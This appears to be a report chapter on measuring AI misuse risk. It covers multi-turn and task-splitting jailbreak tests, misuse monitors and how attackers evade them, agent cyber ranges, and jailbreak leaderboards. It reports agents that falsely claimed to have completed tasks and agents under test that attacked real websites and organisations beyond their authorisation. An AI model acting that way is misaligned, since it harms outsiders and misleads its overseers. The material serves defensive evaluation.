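Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see where they disagree. The numbers do help with this, because two people who both call a risk "moderate" may not notice that one expects 1,100 fraudsters and the other 5,000.

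Better data could gradually replace some of the guesses. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which represent how the parts of a risk depend on one another and update the estimates as evidence arrives. Suppose experts expect a 3% success rate, and an analyst gives that opinion the weight of 100 attempts. Investigators then observe 1,000 attempts, of which 20 succeed:

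(3 + 20) / (100 + 1,000) = 2.1%

The new estimate is much closer to the observed 2% than to the experts' 3%. But if investigators mostly catch clumsy fraudsters, the true success rate may be higher than either figure. Updating on detected cases as if they were typical can therefore make a biased estimate look more precise.

Multiplication also doesn't suit every purpose. Guru and colleagues score banned accounts from 0 to 100 by adding points for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. If they multiplied the points, someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero, and investigators might ignore the account. The score helps investigators decide what to look at first, but it is not a forecast and does not belong in the harm formula.

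### Threats with no precedent

Scenarios based on past cases may miss new kinds of attack. Lukošiūtė and Swanda raise this objection to their own framework and say they have probably overlooked important factors. An ability that no criminal uses today may become useful when prices fall or someone builds better software around it. On this view, testers should measure a wide range of abilities and treat the results as an early warning.

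GTG-1002 supports the objection. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 ATT&CK techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors. The group stood out because its software let Claude chain the techniques together and decide what to do next, and ATT&CK had no category for this. Someone writing scenarios from ATT&CK could have listed every technique and still missed the main danger.

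The objection is even stronger for biological weapons. Anthropic's five biology cases involve working scientists whose research could be used for good or harm, and the company does not claim that they intended harm. We can't tell from these cases how often people try to make a weapon with a model's help, or how often they would succeed, and it would be unreasonable to wait for a recorded attack before writing the scenario.

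But testers can't cover every imaginable threat either, and some imagined threats never become common. Lukošiūtė and Swanda give the example of images altered to fool AI vision systems. Researchers have written thousands of papers on them over a decade, but there are hardly any documented cases of criminals using the mathematically optimised versions to cause harm. Attackers who want to fool a camera tend to do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

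A sensible compromise is to start with a recorded case and change one field at a time. In the dating-app case, for example, the studio needed people for live video calls. A tester could ask what would happen if a model handled those too. The number of workers would no longer limit the number of calls, and a victim who asked for a call as proof would get a convincing fake. That ability would be worth testing before any threat report described it, though an estimate of the harm in dollars would be mostly guesswork.

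## Testing conversations and requests split across sessions

Someone who wants help with a romance scam doesn't have to mention it in the first message. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's November 2026 post in which a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may seem harmless, so a grader who saw only one would have little reason to object to a helpful answer, but the conversation as a whole can reveal an intention to target vulnerable people.

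People can also divide a harmful task into parts and ask for each part in a separate conversation. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities. They had language models draft cover letters and answer interview questions, which honest applicants do too. Even a test of a whole conversation would miss this fraud, because the evidence is spread over several.

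### Scripted dialogues and simulated users

The simplest way to test a conversation is to write the user's messages in advance and send them in order. Every model gets the same messages, so testers can compare models fairly and rerun the test after each change to a safeguard. Some scripts also supply the assistant's earlier replies, so the model writes only the last one. This gives testers more control, but if the scripted assistant reveals harmful information in its third reply, testers can't tell whether the model would have refused at that point.

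Scripted messages can also stop matching the model's replies. If the fourth message thanks the model for a letter it has just refused to write, the rest of the test measures very little. A real scammer would have argued, reworded the request or given up.

Testers can avoid this problem by simulating the user with a second language model, which receives a goal and writes each message after reading the latest reply. Anthropic recommends this approach, and Business Standard notes that it lets conversations develop differently when testers repeat them.

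A simulated user gives testers less control over what each model is told. One model may fail more often than another because it is less safe, or because its simulated user happened to produce a more persuasive story. Testers therefore need to run many conversations per model, with the same simulator and instructions each time. If the simulator drifts from its goal or produces less convincing lies than a criminal would, the tested model looks safer than it is. If the simulator continues long after most people would have given up, the model may look more dangerous than it is.

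Testers can combine the two methods by using simulated users to find failures, then saving those conversations as scripts to check whether a fix worked.

### When one bad reply fails the conversation

In Anthropic's design, a model fails the whole conversation if it responds inappropriately at any point. This makes sense for misuse, because a scammer who gets a usable plan on the twentieth try has it even if the model refused the first 19 times. Averaging the scores of the 20 replies would give the model 95% for that conversation.

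The rule also makes long conversations harder to pass. If turns are independent, the formula for repeated attempts at a capability test, 1 − (1 − p)^k, also gives the chance that a conversation fails. With a 2% failure rate per turn, about 33% of 20-turn conversations would fail. Scores under this rule are therefore comparable only between conversations of similar length.

Turns usually aren't independent, though, because the model responds to the whole conversation so far. A refusal shows the user what to change in the next message, and a partial answer gives the model something to continue from.

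The same average of 2% per turn can therefore produce very different failure rates for whole conversations. If all the bad replies come from conversations that go wrong at every turn, only 2% of conversations fail, but if no conversation has more than one bad reply, 40% fail. Testers should count the failed conversations directly instead of calculating the number from a rate per turn.

Strict grading has drawbacks too. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies and its errors are independent, it will fail about 18% of faultless 20-turn conversations, so checking the grader against human experts matters even more than usual. Like other pass/fail scoring, the rule ignores severity, so testers should record how serious the first bad reply was and when it came.

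### What happened over 51 replies

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured how safety changes when a simulated user keeps pursuing the same harmful request. They tested three open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. The two requests were for specialised medical advice that should come from a professional and for dangerous information about building weapons. In each conversation, a second copy of the model under test played the user. A separate model, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

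For short conversations, Salmani and Lewis explored a complete tree. The model wrote two alternative replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two responses to each of those, and so on until the model's sixth reply. This produced 2,048 conversations, and they repeated the process with ten random seeds for each model and request. The number of branches doubles with every message, so they couldn't continue the tree much further. For longer conversations, they sampled 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request and followed them to the 51st reply.

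| Model | Request | Safe: 1st reply | Safe: 6th reply | Safe: 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

None of the three models gave an unsafe first reply to the weapons request, so the formula for independent turns would predict no failures in a conversation of any length. But by the sixth reply, 39% to 48% of the replies were unsafe. Most of the decline came early. Llama's share of safe replies fell 39 percentage points over the first six replies and another 17 over the next 45.

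The simulated user might have become more aggressive, so Salmani and Lewis had Llama Guard label its messages too. As the conversations went on, Llama Guard generally rated more of the user's messages safe, while the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further ones more likely. But they acknowledge that a message can look safe and still pursue the harmful goal. For example, "Please continue" is harmful when it follows a harmful reply.

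Studies of jailbreaks generally stop a conversation once the attack succeeds. Salmani and Lewis continued past the first unsafe reply, so their figures for later replies include conversations in which the model had already failed. They don't report these conversations separately, so we can't tell how often a model recovered after its first failure or kept helping. They recommend that future tests measure recovery. Their figures still set a minimum failure rate for whole-conversation grading. Since 85% of Gemma's medical conversations had an unsafe 51st reply, at least 85% would fail under Anthropic's rule.

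Salmani and Lewis call their results a proof of concept, and the design supports no stronger claim. Thousands of conversations about two requests can't show how models handle other requests, and bad medical advice isn't necessarily misuse. The same model played both sides, so weaker models faced weaker opponents. No human checked Llama Guard's labels, and the hostile conversation around a reply may have influenced them. Because both opening requests were harmful, the study doesn't show how often Llama Guard would flag the 51st reply in an innocent conversation.

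Some evidence suggests that commercial models have the same weakness. Cisco (2026), which sells security products, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Single-message attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks over several messages succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time. The model with the 2.19% rate failed against 11.16% of the longer attacks, which was not the lowest rate, so a buyer who looked only at the single-message results could have picked the wrong model.

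### Two election tests with different tasks

Developers' own tests can show a similar gap. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives results for 600 election prompts, 300 of them harmful, such as requests for misinformation, and 300 legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but one.

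Anthropic also tested the models in simulated multi-turn conversations based on the steps people might take in an influence operation (a coordinated attempt to manipulate public opinion, for example with fake personas). Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90% of the time.

Conversation length may not explain the whole six-point drop in Opus 4.7's score, because the tasks also differed. Half of the 600 prompts were legitimate, and the harmful ones covered election misuse in general. The simulations focused on influence operations, which may be harder to recognise even in a single message. To isolate the effect of conversation, testers would have to pursue the same goals both in a single message and over several turns.

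The 94% is also hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic counted. If it is the share of conversations with no bad replies, about one conversation in 17 went wrong. If it is the share of replies that were appropriate, and the turns were independent, about 54% of ten-reply conversations would have had no bad replies. Anthropic adds that the deployed models have extra monitoring and instructions, so neither figure shows how often real operators would succeed.

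In a third test, Anthropic checked whether models could plan and run a whole influence campaign without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task when their safeguards were in place. Without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic thinks they would still need substantial human direction.

### When every request looks innocent

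Brown and colleagues built a benchmark for the harder case, in which a person divides a task among separate requests. Their imagined attacker has a weak model that will answer anything and a strong model that refuses harmful requests. They define the attacker's gain from the strong model as:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Misuse uplift here is r_attack minus r_weak, where r_attack is the share of a set of harmful tasks, T, that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone. It is narrower than the uplift measured in a study with human participants, because it compares a strong model with a weak one and involves no people.

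Existing tests couldn't measure this difference well. With a simple jailbreak, most models scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, so a strong model had little to add. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP's questions without refusing, so there were no safeguards to get around. Brown and colleagues needed questions that weak models get wrong, models with safeguards refuse, and strong models without safeguards can answer. They generated 4,800 candidates and filtered them to 50 multiple-choice questions on biology, plus some on cybersecurity.

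The table shows the share of the biology questions the attacker answered correctly. Each method could call the strong model 12 times per question.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Divided into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

GPT-5 looks very safe in the first column and fairly safe in the second, but it answered 48.3% of the partial requests, and these answers raised the attacker's score to 50.6%. If each question has four options, guessing would score 25%, so the uplift is about 26 points. With direct questions, the uplift would be about −24 points, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer and the attacker would do better by guessing. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused much less often, dividing the task was slightly less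 effective than the best jailbreak.

Brown and colleagues tested whether the gain came from avoiding refusals or from using the strong model several times. On WMDP questions that the strong model was willing to answer, dividing the questions gave worse results than asking them directly, which makes avoided refusals the better explanation.

Like other multiple-choice tests, the benchmark is weak evidence of whether anyone could carry out an attack, so it is a better guide to weaknesses in safeguards. No expert wrote the answer key. Brown and colleagues accepted an answer if three strong models all gave it, and those models could share a mistake. With only 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. The uplift also depends on the weak model, Qwen2.5-7B from 2024. An attacker with a better downloadable model might need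 less help, which would lower the uplift even if the strong model's safeguards stayed the same.

### Detecting a user instead of a message

Refusing individual requests offers limited protection if each one looks innocent, so Brown and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could detect the attacker. They report the results as AUC, the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

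An earlier version of Llama Guard, reading one prompt at a time, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the divided requests. After training on examples of the attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76. Brown and colleagues then had monitors judge a user's history of 10 to 400 requests by reading up to 30 of the most suspicious ones together. The trained Llama Guard improved only to 0.79, but a larger general-purpose model, Llama-3-70B, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Combining evidence from separate conversations seems to help, at least when the monitor can detect the connection.

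These tests assume the company can link all of an attacker's requests to one user. That is often untrue of real offenders, such as the influence operator in Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts. A realistic test would run the same task from one account, then from several, and report how often the monitor catches it in each case. It should also include a version in which the attacker gets some parts from another company's model, so that neither company sees the whole task, however much history its monitor keeps.

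Testers also need innocent users who resemble the harmful ones. If every harmful history is about biology and every innocent one is about cooking, a monitor can get a perfect score by flagging every history about biology. Brown and colleagues avoided this by dividing ordinary WMDP questions in the same way and using the parts as innocent requests. For the romance-fraud scenario, a good match would be someone who really is helping a widowed aunt with a dating profile and asks as many questions about it as the fraudster does.

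A catch rate means little without its false-alarm rate. AUC doesn't provide a false-alarm rate, because that rate depends on how suspicious a user must look before the monitor reacts. Brown and colleagues found that false alarms could rise sharply when harmful requests made up a smaller share of a user's history. This is a serious problem in practice because an offender may also use the account for ordinary work.

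A low false alarm rate per conversation can also become a high rate per person. Even at the 1% rate of Anthropic's self-assessment monitor, someone with 100 innocent conversations would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. But the errors probably fall mostly on people who work on sensitive subjects, so a company that monitors users needs to measure false alarms per user and per profession.

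In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have the model give each conversation a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation, so an innocent biologist needn't lose her account because of one false alarm. They report that, since June 2026, the monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

But review takes time, and a monitor that identifies an attacker after the last request is too late to prevent the harm, though it could help investigators. Brown and colleagues count a defence as successful only if it flags the user before the task is complete, but an AUC calculated from sampled histories doesn't show whether this happened. Testers could report how much of the task the attacker had finished when the alarm came, since an alarm after two of 12 requests might still prevent the harm.

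## Testing agents on whole tasks in realistic environments

An agent can send emails, run code and move files itself, whereas a chatbot's harmful answer does nothing until a person acts on it. Testers therefore have to check what changed in the accounts and computers the agent could reach, rather than rely on the agent's own report.

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks probing and attacking six agents that had email accounts, storage and permission to run commands. Several times, an agent reported finishing a task when the system's state showed it hadn't. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. The study gives no failure rates, which would require repeated runs of the same task.

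### From single steps to a finished task

Suppose a task has n steps and an agent gets each one right with probability p. If errors are independent and the agent can't repair them, its chance of finishing is:

P(finish) = pⁿ

An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on each of 32 steps would finish only about 19% of its attempts. On average, it would complete about 15 steps before stopping. It would finish more often if it noticed failed steps and could retry each one once.

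| Success per step | Finishes 32 steps, no repair | Finishes 32 steps, one retry per failed step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time gains more from a single retry than from raising that rate to 99%. Tests of isolated steps don't measure this ability to recover.

Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, built a benchmark of multi-stage attacks to test how well models chain tasks together. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix errors that their own actions caused. Irregular's later *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows a similar gap for two OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on short network-attack tasks but 27% on the multi-stage scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra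 averaged 100% and 59%. The scenarios also differ from the short tasks in content, so chaining may not explain the entire gap. But because Astra reached the maximum score on the short tasks, only the scenarios could show how much better it was than Sol.

Recording only whether an agent finished the task leaves out what it achieved before it stopped. An agent that stops at step 20 of 32 may already have stolen passwords, and a skilled person could take over from there. The people behind GTG-1002, for example, stepped in at the main decision points. Counting steps can also mislead, because some steps are much harder or more harmful than others. Testers can avoid both problems by reporting the share of runs that reach each important milestone.

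### Refusing a malicious task and failing at it

Tests of whether agents will carry out malicious tasks have become more realistic since AgentHarm (2024). AgentHarm uses imitation tools, so an email tool can return a confirmation without sending anything. This makes the test easy and safe to repeat, but imitation tools rarely fail in the ways real software does. OS-Harm and OpenAgentSafety (both 2025) let agents use working programs inside an isolated computer. OpenAgentSafety also simulates other people, some of whom have bad intentions.

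| Test | Tasks | Tools | Grading | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories | Imitation tools | Written criteria for each task, partly applied by an LLM judge | Leading models complied with many tasks without a jailbreak |
| OS-Harm | 150 tasks covering misuse, hidden instructions in what the agent reads, and the model's own mistakes | A virtual desktop with ordinary programs | An LLM judge reviews the run | Models complied with many of the misuse requests |
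| OpenAgentSafety | More than 350 tasks | Browser, files, command line and messaging | Checks on the system's state, plus an LLM judge | Unsafe behaviour in 51% to 73% of vulnerable tasks, depending on the model |
| Shapira and colleagues | Open-ended attacks over two weeks | Live email, chat, storage and commands | Researchers documented cases | 11 case studies of failures |

Of the four, only AgentHarm deals purely with malicious requests. The 51% to 73% range for OpenAgentSafety includes cases where the user meant no harm, so it isn't a misuse rate.

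Two agents can also get the same reassuring score for opposite reasons. Suppose each receives 100 malicious tasks. The first refuses 80 and finishes 18 of the other 20. The second refuses only 10 and finishes 18 of the other 90. Both complete 18% of the tasks, but a jailbreak could make the first much more dangerous, while the second is limited mainly by its lack of skill and will complete more malicious tasks as soon as the model improves.

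Testers should therefore report refusals, failed attempts and completions separately. AgentHarm does some of this by reporting a separate score for the tasks that the model didn't refuse. That score can still be misleading, because a model may refuse the hardest or most harmful tasks and attempt the easy ones. AgentHarm also includes legitimate versions of the same tasks, which give a better idea of what the model could do if its safeguards failed. An agent may also refuse partway through a task, for example after sending some fraudulent emails, so testers need to record what it did before it stopped.

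### Inside The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tries to keep refusals out of its tests of hacking ability, as Anthropic does with its helpful-only models. It runs some of these tests in cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where testers can try attacks without touching real systems. AISI built the ranges because capture-the-flag challenges test skills one at a time.

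The Last Ones is a range that represents a company's network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes about 20 computers in four separate parts of the network. The agent starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

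In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions. Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI thought GPT-5.5's performance suggested that the recent gains weren't limited to one family of models.

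Ten attempts are too few to compare models precisely. A result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment, gave better evidence that the newer version had improved. The earlier version couldn't complete it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had warned that the earlier failure didn't show the model was weak at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers.

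A few hard steps may stop most runs. If all 32 steps were equally hard for Opus 4.6, its average of 16 would mean about 95% success per step, and it should have finished about a fifth of its runs. It finished none of 10, which would then happen only about 9% of the time. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that AISI tested later, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI says a stall may mean that the model lacks a particular hacking skill or that it can't sustain a long plan. Testers could investigate by starting new runs at the step where the model usually stops. If it still fails there, poor memory of the earlier steps isn't the main cause.

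AISI draws the limited conclusion from the April result that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once someone has given it access. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

Defenders can make a large difference over a long attack. Suppose each step of a 32-step attack has a 3% chance of alerting a defender, who then shuts the agent out. Only about 38% of full attacks would go unnoticed. A model that finishes 60% of its undefended runs would finish about 23% of defended ones, if failure and detection were independent. Each retry would also give defenders another chance to notice the agent.

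Other features of the test may make models look weaker than they are. Performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, and no person helped the agent when it got stuck. An attacker might also pay for many attempts. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. If a model at that price succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, each success would cost about $283 on average, a small sum for many criminal groups.

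By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed the full simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*. AISI had predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer separate the strongest models.

### Adding defenders and real systems

AISI had only two ranges in May, so a model's result could depend heavily on one awkward step. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes software that builds ranges automatically. AI agents connect environments that each contain a single vulnerability, and other agents carry out the whole attack to confirm that it works. The software produced 1,148 ranges based on 287 attack chains, which vary in the length of the attack, the size of the network and the information the attacker receives. The models were much better at the early break-ins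 than at continuing through several machines. The method may discard ranges that the checking agents can't solve, which would be the most useful ones for testing stronger models.

Adding more ranges would still leave tests without defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests with active defenders, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) sets a defending agent against the attacker. The attacker receives the address of an entry point but no network map or passwords. A low score in such a test may reflect a weak attacker or a strong defender, so testers would need to use the same defender for every model and preferably repeat the test without one.

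In June 2026, Irregular's *FrontierCyber* introduced a benchmark based on real phones, databases, browsers and other systems. The testers plant no vulnerabilities and don't tell the agent where to look. For each challenge, they specify the system, the objective, and the agent's starting position, including its tools and budget. The objective might be to read a file that the agent shouldn't be able to access. A hidden value becomes visible only if the agent succeeds, so it can't pass just by claiming success. Other hidden markers record partial progress.

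Testers who plant a vulnerability have a good idea of how hard the challenge is, but Irregular has to predict the difficulty from features such as the system's complexity and defences. The results for two OpenAI models suggest these predictions are still rough.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

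Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra solved a larger share of the Hard ones than of the Medium ones. The improvement in the total solved is much clearer, from 34 of 226 challenges to 86. Irregular concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though it didn't successfully attack fully hardened targets.

Real systems also make results harder to compare over time. A challenge gets easier once someone publishes the vulnerability, and it may become impossible once the maker fixes it. Irregular therefore says that comparisons need to use the same version of the benchmark, with runs at the same time. It used the same version for Sol and Astra but doesn't give the dates of the runs. Outsiders can't check the solutions, because Irregular is withholding technical details while the makers deal with the vulnerabilities.

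Even these tests are only partly realistic. In one successful browser attack, Irregular had turned off a protection that normally limits the damage, so the attack alone wouldn't fully compromise an ordinary browser. Axios reports that Wiz and Vals AI are developing similar benchmarks, which may show whether the models' ranking depends on choices like this.

### Keeping tests away from real targets

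A more realistic test can also give an agent more ways to reach people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve two ranges. AISI left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

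Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of those runs, or 21% of the 43 in which AISI tested it. This rate is a poor guide to how the model would behave elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because some agents reused accounts and files that others had left behind. In several runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. But this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in some runs with correct instructions.

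OpenAI (2026) described a separate incident at Irregular, in a test that should have had no internet access. A configuration error left the connection open, and the name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain. Testers had told the model that it had no internet access, and it broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

In July, OpenAI models under test also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* argues that this ability wasn't surprising, because several benchmarks, including AISI's ranges, had already pointed to it. The argument was made in hindsight, but it suggests that a high score on an undefended range can be a useful warning about real systems. None of these incidents was misuse in the usual sense, since nobody had asked the agents to attack outsiders. But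 a person who got past the safeguards might be able to use the same skills for a deliberate attack.

AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It said it was building finer network controls into its ranges and adding monitoring that could flag or block an action during a run. In July, its general security monitoring raised the alarm only after the activity had begun. AISI is also adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

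OpenAI promised to review how it approves internet access and the use of reduced safeguards in outside tests. It also promised to review what it expects for monitoring these tests and deciding when to stop a run. Irregular paused the affected tests and added protections.

These restrictions make some results harder to interpret. Without the internet, an agent can't download a tool it needs or read about a newly discovered vulnerability, so it may fail where a real attacker with the same model would succeed. Testers can supply offline copies of common tools, but then they won't learn which others the agent would have found. They also can't let the agent try to deceive real people, so they have to use simulated ones.

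Blocking an agent partway through a run also leaves evaluators unsure whether it would have finished by a permitted route. Suppose an agent completes 30 of 100 runs, fails 50, and is blocked in 20. Its success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, so reporting only the 30% could understate its ability.

A simulated internet can recover some of this information. In September, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Testers can watch this behaviour without putting outsiders at risk, but they have to build convincing copies of the websites, services and people an agent might try to reach.

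## Measuring how much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

AISI switched off the developers' cyber filters before testing agents on its ranges. A criminal can't do that, and must either get past a commercial model's safeguards or find a model without any. How hard this is depends on both the criminal and the model.

Testers usually report the strength of safeguards as an attack success rate, which is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose 2% of thieves open a bicycle lock. A buyer would want to know whether they had ten seconds or an hour, whether they brought bolt cutters, and whether they had stolen a bicycle before.

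An average success rate can also hide the most effective attacks. If testers try 1,000 attacks on 100 harmful requests each and 2% of the attempts succeed, every attack may have worked on two requests, or 20 attacks may have worked on all 100 and the rest on none. In the second case, an attacker needs to find only one of those 20 to get past the safeguards on every request tested.

### What the rate leaves out

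Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards for prize money. In one set of results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, ever broke one. If everyone had sent the average of about 1,260 messages, each with a 2.8% chance of success, practically everyone would have succeeded at least once. Some people probably gave up early and others were probably much more skilled, so the 2.8% average doesn't describe either group.

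Rewards affect how long people keep trying. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the version that opened in October 2026 offered $300,000 in prizes. A contestant may stop when the prize no longer seems worth the time, while someone planning an attack may have different reasons to continue.

Professional testers may run out of time. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some were getting days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Their failure to break a model in four days is weak evidence that an attacker with six months would also fail.

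The effort needed also depends on the attacker's access, including which settings they can change. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the success rate of attacks over several messages against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast differed by more than 40 percentage points depending on whether its reasoning mode was on. An attacker who can choose the setting will choose the weaker one, so reporting only the result for the stronger setting would be misleading.

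### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Attackers also read each refusal and try something else, which testing with a fixed list of old attacks doesn't capture. Developers can block the exact prompts on a public list, and their models will then score better on it even if slightly different prompts still work.

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI had people attack defended models over several messages, using harmful goals from HarmBench. These attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time, while automated, single-message attacks on the same defences had reported success rates in the single digits. The models are old now. The comparison also changes both the attacker and the length of the conversation, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

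Cisco compared single messages with longer attacks and found a similar jump for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from about 18% to 73%. But the rates for Amazon's three Nova models went down. Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate for single messages but the lowest of all 15 models, about 8%, for longer attacks. Attackers who can adapt should do at least as well, since they could always start with the single message that works, so the two tests probably used different attacks. Cisco recommends a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, and more than half of the models it tested had a gap about that large.

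Fixed attacks are still useful for comparing models, as scripted conversations are.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models using fixed attacks, which did not change in response to a model's replies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled the attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. A program combined the blocks at random to make 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red teamer chose the combinations for another 500.

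The team tested them on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests were highly technical and half were openly harmful. Trying every attack on every request was impractical, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half of these were tried on 24 new requests, and those that passed that round were tried on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain. The screening probably missed few universal jailbreaks, because an attack with a true success rate of 75% would fail the first round only about 3% of the time.

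| Model | Universal jailbreaks: 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks: 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The totals depend on how many attacks of each kind FAR.AI decided to run, so the separate results for each kind are more informative. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's were universal jailbreaks. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. With the same model and building blocks, the success rate was at least twelve times higher when the expert made the choices, though another expert might have done better or worse.

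The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the random and expert success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer can therefore use a low-effort automated search to find where safeguards are weak, but not to estimate how badly they would fail against someone competent.

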